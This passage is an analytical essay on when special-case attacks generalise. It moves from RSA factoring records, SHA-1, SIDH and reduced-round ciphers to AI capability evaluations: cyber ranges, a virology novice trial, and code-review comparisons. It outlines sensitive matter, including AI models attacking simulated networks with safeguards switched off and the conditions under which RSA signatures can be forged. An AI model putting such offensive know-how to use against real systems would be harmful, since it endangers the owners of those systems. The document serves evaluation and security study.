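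Rose's admittedly rough recollection is that Lenstra told the conference audience 1024 bits sounded "about 5 times easier now" than 768 bits had in 1999. This compares two steps, each measured from the record before it. Someone who has just factored a 768-bit modulus still needs 1,200 times as much computing power, or better methods, to factor a 1024-bit one, but that is a smaller increase than the one needed to reach 768 bits from the previous record.

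Aoki and colleagues concluded from this that it would be "unwise to have much faith" in 1024-bit moduli for more than a few years. They pointed out that the first published factorisation of a 512-bit modulus was less than ten years old, that they kept reaching their milestones, and that the next step after 768 bits was relatively smaller. Their conclusion did not depend on a breakthrough. They had seen no major progress in factoring algorithms for existing hardware since 1989, only a steady stream of refinements, which they expected to continue.

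The argument supports planning for the end of 1024-bit keys, but setting a date also requires a rate of progress. The 2009 paper by Bos and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2007 factorisation, tried to estimate one. In each of the previous two decades, researchers had overcome a roughly thousandfold increase in difficulty. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 100 per decade, and better software, probably along with more patience, for the rest. If a 768-bit modulus was factored in 2010, as they expected, the same pace would lead to the first public factorisation of a 1024-bit modulus in about 2020. Doing it by 2015 would require algorithms to become about a hundred times better within five years, which would be unprecedented without a major breakthrough. They judged the risk to be small until at least 2014.

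This forecast allows more time than "a few years" suggests, though it covers only what academics working in the open could do. The same paper estimates that an attack in 2009 would have needed about two years on a few million processor cores, with plenty of memory in each machine. The paper describes this as feasible in principle and cheaper than some other scientific projects.

Estimates of the computation needed for an attack were also falling. A comment under Schneier's post cites earlier work by Thorsten Kleinjung, a co-author of the 2007 paper, which estimated that sieving for a 1024-bit modulus would take 12 million PCs just under a year. The 2009 estimate was 2 to 4 million core-years. Some of the difference may come from changed assumptions, but anyone relying on the margin had to allow for lower estimates as well as actual improvements in attacks.

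### What Lenstra said and what people heard

Lenstra put the conclusion more strongly to the press. Asked whether the writing was on the wall for 1024-bit encryption, he answered with "an unqualified yes". Schneier quotes this along with Lenstra's explanation that the standard was still secure for the moment, because a number with a special form is much easier to factor. The quotation is compatible with the paper because it is a warning about the future, but it omits how far away that future was. Most readers of the news would never see the 700-bit estimate or the formula.

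Lenstra said it had previously taken nine years to get from factoring a special number to factoring an ordinary one of the same length, 155 digits. Researchers factored the special number in 1990 and the ordinary one, a 512-bit modulus, in 1999. Nine years from 2007 would be 2016, but Lenstra declined to make a prediction, advising people only to "stay tuned". Neowin's *Researcher*, a summary of an interview with him, gives a range of five to ten years.

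One precedent is thin evidence, and the two cases differ in two ways. In 1990 the general version of the sieve did not yet exist in usable form, and part of the nine years went into developing it. It was ready by 2007, so the wait could be shorter. But the gap in difficulty between special and ordinary numbers widens with length, which would tend to make the wait longer. By the rough growth rates that Bos and colleagues give for the two versions, the gap is almost twenty times wider at 1024 bits than at 512. Nobody could have known in 2007 which difference would matter more. According to the comment under Schneier's post, Kleinjung expected 1024 bits to take "many years".

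Several journalists reported the warning as news of an imminent break. iTnews' *Clock ticking on 1024-bit encryption safety* changed the question Lenstra was asked, so that his "unqualified yes" became the answer to whether 1024-bit encryption was dead. Its next paragraph says the standard is still secure. Millman's *Scientists close to cracking 1024-bit RSA encryption* describes the team as "very close" to success and gives the number's length as 307 bits instead of 307 digits. A desktop computer could factor a 307-bit number in a few hours.

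The coverage also left out the 768-bit milestone. McCloskey (2007), in *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption*, called 1024-bit keys "the next hurdle". De Maesschalck (2007), in *1024-bit RSA not safe enough anymore?*, relayed a report from the news site Ars Technica that compared the new result with the ordinary 200-digit modulus of 2005. The 307-digit number had taken less time because it had a special form and the team had used more computing power, but a reader could easily conclude that factoring had sped up enormously. Ornes (2007), in *38. Math Advance Threatens Computer Security*, wrote that internet security "may be on its last legs", although the article ends with Lenstra's estimate that a random 1024-bit number would be more than a thousand times harder. The Mathematical Association of America did better, reporting that 1024-bit encryption remained secure for the moment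 and explaining why.

Specialists made similar mistakes. Schneier sensibly told anyone still using 1024-bit keys to "wake up", but he added that the techniques "can be generalized". That was true of the matrix step but not of the speed gained from the number's special form. In the next issue of his newsletter, he told readers to expect regular 1024-bit numbers to be factored soon (quoted from another user's message in Post, 2007, *RSA 1024 ridiculous*). In October a contributor to the mailing list treated 307 digits as 1024 bits, "near enough", and said the key length had failed early. Cochran pointed out that the number had a special form.

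The better-informed disagreements were about what to do. Metzger thought 1024 bits was no longer enough for high-value uses. Gutmann told another contributor that the risk was close to negligible for most purposes, since criminals were fooling users with fake websites and didn't need to factor keys. Metzger agreed about the criminals but said that, for most applications, asking for a 2048-bit key cost no more than asking for a 1024-bit one. Duchovni was content with 1024-bit keys for certificates that expired in a year, but not for those lasting 10 to 20 years. People who agreed on every fact about the factorisation could still give different advice, depending on how long a key had to last and what else could go wrong.

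### Questions to ask of a special-case result

The same reading works for a report that an AI model has succeeded at an easier version of a dangerous task.

1. What makes this version easier, and does the real task share it? In a hacking puzzle, somebody has planted a flaw and the model knows there is one to find. The owner of a real system is trying to leave none.
2. How difficult a version of the real task could the same effort handle? AI evaluators rarely have anything as good as the 700-bit estimate, and if they can't produce one they should say so instead of guessing from the headline score.
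3. Which parts of the method would work just as well without the easy feature? A model may have needed hints to choose its target and then planned and corrected its work without any. The second ability could be useful to an attacker who supplies the target.
4. What was holding earlier attempts back, and is it still doing so? A modest score deserves attention if the model got past the point where all its predecessors had failed.
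5. What result would come next, between this one and the real task, and how big a step would it be? It is best to write this down beforehand, because people who have just seen a model pass a test tend to find reasons why the test was easy.
6. Does the claim concern what is safe today, or how long it will stay safe? A developer can truthfully say that a model is below a threshold while expecting the next one to cross it.

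## How often special-case results in cryptography carried over

To judge whether a special-case result will carry over, one can look at what followed earlier ones. Lenstra did this in 2007, citing the nine years between the factorisation of 2^512 + 1, a number of special form, and that of RSA-155, an ordinary modulus with as many digits. Only a few years before RSA-155 was factorised, people had considered 512-bit moduli very safe, according to *Information and Computation*, a survey written soon afterwards. The survey reports that the advice by then was 768 bits for personal use, 1024 for companies and 2048 where security mattered most.

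The 2007 factorisation started a second such interval, at about 1024 bits. It has not ended, and it is already more than twice as long as the first.

### Ordinary moduli after 2007

RSA-155 is one of the challenge numbers that RSA Security began publishing in 1991. Cook (2026) warns in *New RSA number factored* that their names are confusing, because the number after the hyphen is sometimes the length in decimal digits and sometimes the length in bits. RSA-768, named for its bits, is therefore smaller than RSA-260, named for its digits. The table below gives the main records in bits. Its last column uses the growth formula T(b) to compare the work for each with that for a 768-bit modulus.

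| Ordinary modulus | Bits | Factored | Work by T(b), with 768 bits as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-155 | 512 | August 1999 | 1/6,100 |
| RSA-200 | 663 | May 2005 | 1/28 |
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | 1 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 6 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 16 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | 41 |
| Any 1024-bit modulus | 1024 | none published | 1,200 |

The 2007 team had set itself the milestone of factoring a 768-bit modulus, and several of its members helped do it. Kleinjung, Aoki and colleagues (2010), in *Factorization of a 768-bit RSA modulus*, put the sieving at about 1,500 years on a single core. That is roughly eight times the sieving of 2007, the same factor that T(b) predicts between 700 and 768 bits. The match is partly luck, since the processors differed and the 2010 team did about twice the sieving it strictly needed. Still, it suggests that the 700-bit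 estimate was sound. Within three years, researchers had factored an ordinary modulus longer than the 700-bit equivalent of the 2007 number, but after nineteen years they have not factored one as long as the 2007 number itself.

The matrix step went as the 2007 team had hoped. The new matrix was nine times as hard, and Kleinjung and colleagues solved it in 119 days. They had little doubt that the matrix for a 1024-bit modulus would be feasible by 2020.

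They also made two forecasts about factoring a 1024-bit RSA modulus, which they considered about a thousand times harder than factoring a 768-bit one. They were confident that an open academic effort like theirs would not succeed within five years, "unless something dramatic happens in factoring", but thought an optimist might expect success within ten. They advised people to stop using 1024-bit keys within three or four years. The five-year forecast was right. The ten-year forecast was too optimistic about factoring, as was the earlier estimate by Bos and colleagues that a 1024-bit modulus would be factored around 2020.

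The table shows how far off the ten-year forecast was. The difficulty of the largest factored modulus rose about 6,000-fold in the decade before December 2009, but only sixfold in the decade after. Limited effort seems to be part of the reason. The 768-bit factorisation took almost 2,000 core-years and RSA-250 about 2,700, so the later team had faster cores and better software but not much more computing time. Individual cores had also stopped getting faster at the old rate, and there was less reason to spend heavily on a 1024-bit modulus once everyone had been advised to abandon such keys. A long gap in the record may therefore reflect the difficulty of the problem or a lack of funding for attempts.

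Two records then came 16 days apart. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, which anyone could check with one division. Lu joked that the method was pencil and paper. There are about 3 × 10^127 primes of that length, so Lu cannot have found the factor by trying them at random, which is the guess in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* Emmanuel Thomé of the French research institute Inria, who had helped factor RSA-250, told the magazine that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation, which made it "certainly feasible". T(b) gives a similar factor of 2.6.

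The second record has a clearer history. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two factors of that 896-bit number and the date, 19 September, and credits Anthropic's model Claude as a partner. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, identifies Weis as an Anthropic researcher who used idle graphics processors (GPUs). According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on them, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The work used no new mathematics, but Claude's programming, which might have taken a specialist team months, made it possible to use a large stock of hardware that the older software could not run on.

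This makes factoring a 1024-bit modulus look closer than it did in 2020. By T(b), it is about 30 times as hard as factoring RSA-896. At the same efficiency, it would take about 900 GPU-years, or ten months on the roughly 1,100 GPUs implied by a ten-day run for RSA-896. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, that is $16 million to $24 million. The formula ignores memory, and the matrix step could be a problem at that size, so the true cost may well be higher. But the estimate agrees with a separate one from Nadia Heninger, a cryptographer at the University of California San Diego, who says the computing time for one key would cost tens of millions of dollars.

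Nobody had published the factors of a properly made 1024-bit RSA modulus by early December 2026. Some badly made ones, however, are easy to factor. If a faulty random number generator gives two keys a prime in common, comparing their moduli reveals it almost at once. *An Efficient All-to-All GCD Algorithm for Low Entropy RSA Key Factorization* (2024) describes this as a persistent flaw that affects a small percentage of keys on the internet. These breaks are not evidence of how long properly made 1024-bit keys will stay secure. The public record also excludes secret work and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 without naming the algorithms.

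### Forged signatures, without factoring

In September 2026 researchers forged a signature under an ordinary 1024-bit RSA key without learning the prime factors of its modulus. The owner of an RSA key signs a message by applying the private exponent to a number that represents the message, and anyone can check the result with the public key. Heninger, a co-author of the work, said cryptographers had thought that forging a signature required factoring the modulus.

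TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) puts the forgery at 1,380 core-years and factoring the key at 500,000 to a million. It also gives the work in operations, about 2^65 for the forgery and 2^80 for factoring. Factoring therefore takes some 360 to 720 times as much work as the forgery when measured in core-years, but about 33,000 times as much when measured in operations. The core-year ratio is safer to quote, because the figure of 2^80 matches NIST's conventional rating for a 1024-bit key, whereas half a million core-years at two billion operations a second comes to about 2^75, close to the 74 bits that Lenstra and Verheul's method gives.

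The forgery requires raw signing access, meaning that the signer will sign any number the attacker submits. The attacker needs about four billion such signatures, according to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. The attacker collects them before choosing what to forge, so the access can be temporary. Most systems do not offer raw signing because they add padding to each message before signing it. Some blind-signature services do, since their purpose is to sign messages without seeing them. TechSpot says this may expose Privacy Pass, which Apple and Cloudflare use. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, describes the attack as within reach of a state but not yet very practical.

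Ordinary moduli lack the special form that made the 2007 factorisation fast, but cryptographers worked out in the same year that someone with raw signing access could forge signatures about as fast as the special version of the sieve factors special-form numbers. They tested the idea on a 512-bit modulus. Most of the special version's advantage therefore applied to ordinary keys, provided that the attacker wanted a signature and not the key itself. At least for blind-signature services, the first factorisation of a 1024-bit modulus was the wrong event to watch for. For these services, the researchers also lowered their estimate for a 2048-bit key to about 2^90 operations, compared with 2^112 in NIST's table.

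The September team wrote its software by hand, without GPUs or AI tools, and predicted that both would "almost certainly" reduce the resources needed for later attacks. About six weeks later, on 6 November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had repeated the forgery on the same key using 391 core-years, 3.5 times less than the first forgery. The calculation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores, compared with five months for the first. Antipov attributes the gain mainly to better code and organisation, not to a new way of attacking RSA. Two agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 experiments, and nobody debugged the code by hand.

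The conditions were easier than in September. DeepMind's team knew the test problem in advance and used software that imitated a signing device, whereas the first group had used a real hardware module. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) adds that people guided the agents throughout. Heninger and Thomé both worked on the project, so the agents succeeded with expert help.

DeepMind also reported three results that it has not demonstrated at full scale:

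- Padding gives little protection against this kind of forgery if the attacker controls about half of the block to be signed, or more. The researchers checked the mathematics for one common case but did not carry out a complete forgery. The attack does not apply if the signing device hashes the message itself.
- Where the attacker controls only a short, 32-byte part of the block, a new method should be about 1,600 times better than the best earlier one. This is an estimate, and the team has not run the method at a size that matters.
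- Factoring many 1024-bit keys together should become cheaper. The preparation costs about as much as factoring one key, and each further key then costs about 30 times less than before.

The accounts differ on what "before" means in the last of these. WATTBA compares the new cost with that of earlier methods for factoring keys in bulk, but Antipov's wording could also mean the cost of factoring a single key from scratch. Even on that weaker reading, a hundred keys would cost about as much as four or five separate ones. Users who felt safe because no attacker would spend $20 million on one unimportant key would have to reconsider. But nobody has implemented the method, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2048 bits and above remain secure.

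### Two restricted attacks that became full breaks

SHA-1 is a hash function that turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. It should be infeasible to find a collision, two different files with the same fingerprint, because otherwise a forger could get one file signed and then substitute the other. SHA-1 processes a file in blocks, each of which updates an internal state that starts at a value fixed by the standard.

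In October 2015 Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin published a SHA-1 collision in which they chose the starting value. This took ten days on 64 GPUs. It did not break SHA-1 as people use it, since a real attacker has to accept the standard starting value. But they had attacked the same internal function at full strength, and could estimate how much more work the standard value would require. They put the price of a full collision at $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing and urged the industry to withdraw SHA-1 sooner. Sixteen months later, in February 2017, a team from Google and CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. This took about 50 times as much computation as the 2015 collision.

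SIDH, a method for agreeing on a secret key, took longer to break. Its security relied on the difficulty of finding a hidden map between two elliptic curves, but the protocol also required each user to publish where their map sent certain points. In 2017 Christophe Petit showed that this extra information was enough to recover the secret in some variants of SIDH, in which the two users' parameters had very different sizes. His attack did not work on SIKE, the version that SIDH's designers had submitted to NIST, because its parameters were similar in size.

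That answer looked adequate for five years. NIST advanced SIKE to a further round of study in July 2022, and at the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published the attack that broke it. Their attack also used the published points, but it relied on a 1997 theorem that Petit had not used. The discovery that carried over from 2017 was that the points revealed too much. Someone who had asked only whether Petit's method could be extended to balanced parameters would have been reassured, but the scheme would still have been broken.

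### The 2013 advances on discrete logarithms

The discrete logarithm problem is to work out which power a number has been raised to, in arithmetic where results wrap around. Several widely used schemes rely on this being hard, just as RSA relies on factoring being hard. The arithmetic can be done modulo a large prime, or in a field of small characteristic, which is built from polynomials whose coefficients come from a small set such as 0 and 1.

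In 2013 the small-characteristic version became much easier to solve. Between February and May, Antoine Joux and several rival teams raised the record from under 1,000 bits to more than 6,000. In June, Joux, Thomé and two colleagues published an algorithm whose running time grows far more slowly than any earlier algorithm's. The function field sieve had been the leading method until then, but Thomé (2022) labels it "defunct" in *CSE291-14*, a lecture course on the number field sieve.

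At the Black Hat conference that August, a group of security consultants warned of a small but real chance that RSA would become unusable within four or five years. Methods for factoring and for computing discrete logarithms had improved together for decades, and the number field sieve works on both problems. If one version of a problem is broken after thirty years of slow progress, it's reasonable to worry about related problems.

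Thirteen years later, no comparable advance has reached factoring or large prime fields. The new algorithms used an identity that splits a certain polynomial completely into simple factors, which let attackers find useful relations with very little computation. The consultants had reasoned from similarities between the problems, but the attack depended on this identity, which has no known equivalent for whole numbers. The advice to move away from RSA may have been sensible for other reasons, but their estimate of four or five years had no good basis.

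Large prime fields also have a special case, and it can be hard to recognise. In *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016) solved a discrete logarithm modulo a 1024-bit prime in a little over two months on an academic cluster. The prime looked random and met the usual recommendations, but they had secretly built it so that the special version of the sieve would work. A user who takes such a prime from somebody else cannot easily tell that it is weak. The danger is smaller for RSA users, who usually generate their own primes. Still, the fact that a result applies only to special cases should reassure only people who can tell whether their own case is special.

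### Why cryptographers attack weakened ciphers

All the restricted results above were by-products of attempts to break something, or steps towards breaking it. With ciphers, cryptographers create easier problems on purpose. AES, the standard cipher for bulk data since 2001, scrambles each block of a message by repeating an operation called a round. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds, and researchers routinely attack versions with fewer.

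Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives two reasons to study reduced ciphers. Techniques that work on a reduced cipher might one day extend to the full one, and the simpler problem helps researchers estimate how strong the full cipher is. When an attack on all ten rounds fails, researchers learn almost nothing about how close they came. If they can defeat seven rounds but not eight, they have a rough measure of the safety margin and can see whether it is shrinking.

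Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on seven rounds in about a week, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one of its kind, but it is entirely impractical because the attacker would first need to have 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) messages of their choosing encrypted under the secret key. Cryptographers have had attacks on seven rounds since 2000. Mythos sped up an existing attack but did not reach an eighth round, so by the usual measure the margin is still three rounds.

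However, an attack can become far more practical without breaking more rounds. Anthropic also reports an attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices, reduced from 24 rounds to 13. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps of work, far more than anyone could carry out. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The margin is still 11 rounds, but breaking 13 rounds is now practical. Anyone who monitors such a margin should record both the number of rounds broken and the work required to break them.

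When the AES work began, the model reported that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence" and kept proposing other targets until a researcher told it to aim for a hard, original result. A specialist might well have reasoned the same way. Some of the failed attempts that support confidence in a cipher were probably abandoned early because people expected to fail. Two researchers, neither of them an expert in cryptography, took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct, much longer than the model had taken to find it.

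### Reading the record

| Case | Special result | General result | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring, 155 digits | 2^512 + 1, 1990 | RSA-155, 1999 | 9 |
| Factoring, about 1024 bits | 2^1039 − 1, 2007 | None published | 19 so far |
| SHA-1 collisions | Chosen starting value, 2015 | Standard starting value, 2017 | 1.3 |
| SIDH | Unbalanced variants, 2017 | SIKE, 2022 | 5 |
| Discrete logarithms | Small-characteristic fields, 2013 | No comparable advance for large prime fields or factoring | 13 so far |
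| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds, 2000 | No practical attack on 10 rounds | 26 so far |
| Forging 1024-bit RSA signatures | Raw signing access, 2026 | None where the signer hashes the message | Under 1 so far |

Three of the seven carried over, but the share would probably be much lower in a complete list, because these seven are famous cases. A restricted attack usually becomes famous because a full break followed it or because someone publicly predicted one. Cryptographers publish attacks on reduced ciphers every year, and hardly anyone outside the field hears about those that lead nowhere.

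The open cases create a bias in the other direction, because "none" only means none yet. In 2021 this table would have listed SIDH as "4 so far", and a reader might have thought it was safe. A proper estimate would take every restricted attack published in a given year, decide beforehand what would count as the general result, and follow them all for a couple of decades. Among the schemes in CryptanalysisBench with no known practical break, models broke many more scaled-down variants than full-strength versions. This sample is less selective, but it covers a single moment and cannot show how many of the easier successes will carry over later.

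The feature that a special-case attack exploited is a better guide to whether the attack will carry over than the average interval is. The SHA-1 researchers attacked the internal function that every user relied on, and Petit exploited points that every SIDH user published. In both cases the weakness was already present in the real system, and the restriction only limited what an attacker could do with it. By contrast, the small-characteristic algorithms and the special version of the sieve exploited features that ordinary RSA moduli do not have. The forgery result complicates this distinction because raw signing access substituted for the missing feature, so it also matters whether anything else available to an attacker could do the same.

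Whether a special-case result carries over also depends on what is left to do. After the 2015 collision, a full one required only a known amount of computing, which a large company could easily afford. For AES-128, nobody knows how to attack the last three rounds, so more money would not help. HAWK, the signature scheme that Mythos weakened in July, was somewhere in between. Earlier researchers had proved that a hidden symmetry would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but left open whether anyone could. Mythos found such a symmetry. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the attack cut the estimated work for the smallest key size from 2^64 steps to 2^38, and that the designers confirmed the finding. When experts can name the one missing step, a long period without a break is weak reassurance, particularly if few people have looked for that step.

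These distinctions come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, so they fit those cases better than they would have predicted the outcomes. They do help explain the nine years between the factoring of 2^512 + 1 and that of RSA-155. That gap reflects general progress in factoring, not the time it took to adapt the trick used on the first number. Progress later slowed for reasons that had little to do with the special-form result.

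## Whether success on an AI test carries over to the real task

The number factored in 2007 was easier to factor than an ordinary modulus only because of its algebraic form, and Aoki and colleagues could estimate how much difference that made. An AI test usually differs from the real task in several ways, and evaluators rarely know how much each one matters. But results are now available from tests of differing realism in cyber security, biology, software and freelance work. The gap between test and task varies widely among these fields, as does how fast it has closed.

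### How a test is easier than the task

Most benchmarks rely on automatic grading, so their designers pick tasks where a program can check the result, such as finding hidden text or making code pass a set of tests. Much of what people want from real work is harder to check automatically, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code.

Test instructions are also unusually complete. Each task has to be possible from the description alone, so designers supply the files, state the goal and throw out tasks that turn out to be ambiguous. In a real job, finding out what is needed can be a large part of the work.

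Tests of dangerous abilities often leave out the people who would try to stop an attack. Some also start the model partway through the attack, for example with access to a network that a real attacker would first have to break into.

Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards, meaning its training to refuse harmful requests and the filters that block them. This makes the test easier than the same task would be for an ordinary user of the public version, but no easier than it would be for someone who has stolen the model or found a way around its safeguards. Evaluators need to be clear about whether they are testing what the model can do or what the public can do with it, because switching off the safeguards is right only for the first.

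Other conditions make a test harder than the real task. Evaluators cap the computing budget, cut off the internet, forbid human help or allow only one attempt, where a real worker would get feedback and try again. The 2007 factorisation had no comparable restrictions, so everyone could treat it as the easier case. An AI score can be too high or too low as a guide to real performance, and sometimes it is hard to tell which.

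### Two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. A model has to work through a range without help, linking many steps and recovering when something fails. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

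In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, one of AISI's two cyber ranges, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It did not finish the other range, which centres on industrial equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and became the first model to clear both ranges.

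Based on the April result, AISI judged that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had been given network access. The range had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. However, the model was still improving as it approached its computing limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

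AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. AISI planted a weak route through its earlier networks for models to find, but did not plant one in Zero Energy.

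OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

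These runs still differ from a real attack in several ways. Most of the differences below come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Condition in Zero Energy | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| Automated security controls, but no staff watching or responding | Easier |
| More access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, because of a setup error | Easier |
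| Cyber safeguards switched off | Easier than for a member of the public, the same for someone who has got around them |
| A network smaller than most companies', with no cloud systems or real users | Mixed: less to search, but fewer ways in |
| No internet access | Harder |

The setup error did not give the models any login details, but it started them roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence about finding and completing a route inside a hardened network, but much weaker evidence about getting in from outside. It provides no evidence about whether the models could avoid being noticed by a security team.

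Some claims can hold despite these limits. One of OpenAI's criteria for its top cyber threshold, "Critical", is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the threshold. The absence of a security team matters more to a company that wants to know whether its own staff would catch such an attack in time.

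The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which leaves little doubt about how it performs under these conditions. If its true success rate were 75%, it would have about a 3% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But a perfect score doesn't show the limit of what a model can do, and AISI cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than the April network.

GPT-6.2 Astra did not succeed more often than GPT-6 Astra, but its successful runs were typically faster and cheaper. According to Constantin, its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

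Results are more mixed on FrontierCyber, a test run by the security company Irregular in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware products. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% to 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, "elite".

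The older model never succeeded on Zero Energy and the newer one always did, while on real products the newer model did much better than the older one but still fell well short of complete success. Irregular's labels also don't reliably show how hard a challenge is for a model, since GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Someone who saw only one of these tests would get a quite different impression of the newer model's progress depending on which test it was.

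### Laboratory questions and laboratory work

AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests by early 2025. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published that April, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the experts.

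A few months later, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave o3 and other leading models to novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

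The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If the written test had been a good guide to what models could do for a beginner, we would have expected the group with AI to do clearly better.

However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people finished. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

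Pooling the data from all five tasks gives a more sensitive estimate. On a typical task, a novice with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed as a novice without it, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a tenfold increase very unlikely, but the range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. Anthropic's weapons threshold has no numerical definition of "significantly help", so even a precise estimate would not settle whether a model had reached it.

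The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures. In growing cells, the first of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Most of these comparisons are exploratory, but they suggest that the models helped people start and make progress more than they helped them finish.

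The gap between the written test and the laboratory has two plausible explanations. First, a written test may omit much of what a beginner needs. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. Second, the participants may have got less out of the models than a skilled user would have. Models often recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a novice could not easily recognise, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. If the second explanation is right, the gap could shrink as people get better at using AI, even if the models don't improve.

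The models are also old now. For most of the trial, participants had access to the models available in June 2025. GPT-5 arrived with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out six months later. By December 2026, the tested models were well over a year behind the best. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. They tested the models without safety classifiers, so those filters did not hold participants back.

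Even this trial was easier than the real task in some respects. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials. Some of the tasks were simplified, and nobody had to combine them into one continuous project. The trial shows that models' high scores on written questions did not translate into a large gain for novices in mid-2025. It cannot show that novices would gain little from the models of late 2026, and it is even weaker evidence that an experienced biologist would gain little.

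### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Software is a useful comparison because automatic graders and human reviewers can both assess the same piece of work. In open-source projects, maintainers decide whether to merge a contribution into the main code. They care whether it works, but also whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the code.

METR made a small comparison of this kind in August 2025, when it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the code METR reviewed was good enough to merge as it stood. That score of zero understates how useful the code was. METR estimated that an experienced developer would need another 20 to 30 minutes to bring each passing attempt up to standard, about a third of the time the whole task would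 take.

In March 2026 METR reported a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that grades code by running tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 contributions written by AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. On average, the share of contributions that maintainers would accept was about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score.

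Maintainers do not always agree, so METR also had them review human-written code that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of it, and METR adjusted the AI results accordingly. Without that adjustment, readers would have blamed the models for rejections that had more to do with differences among reviewers. Few comparisons between a test and the real task include such a human baseline, and without one it is hard to know what a perfect score would be.

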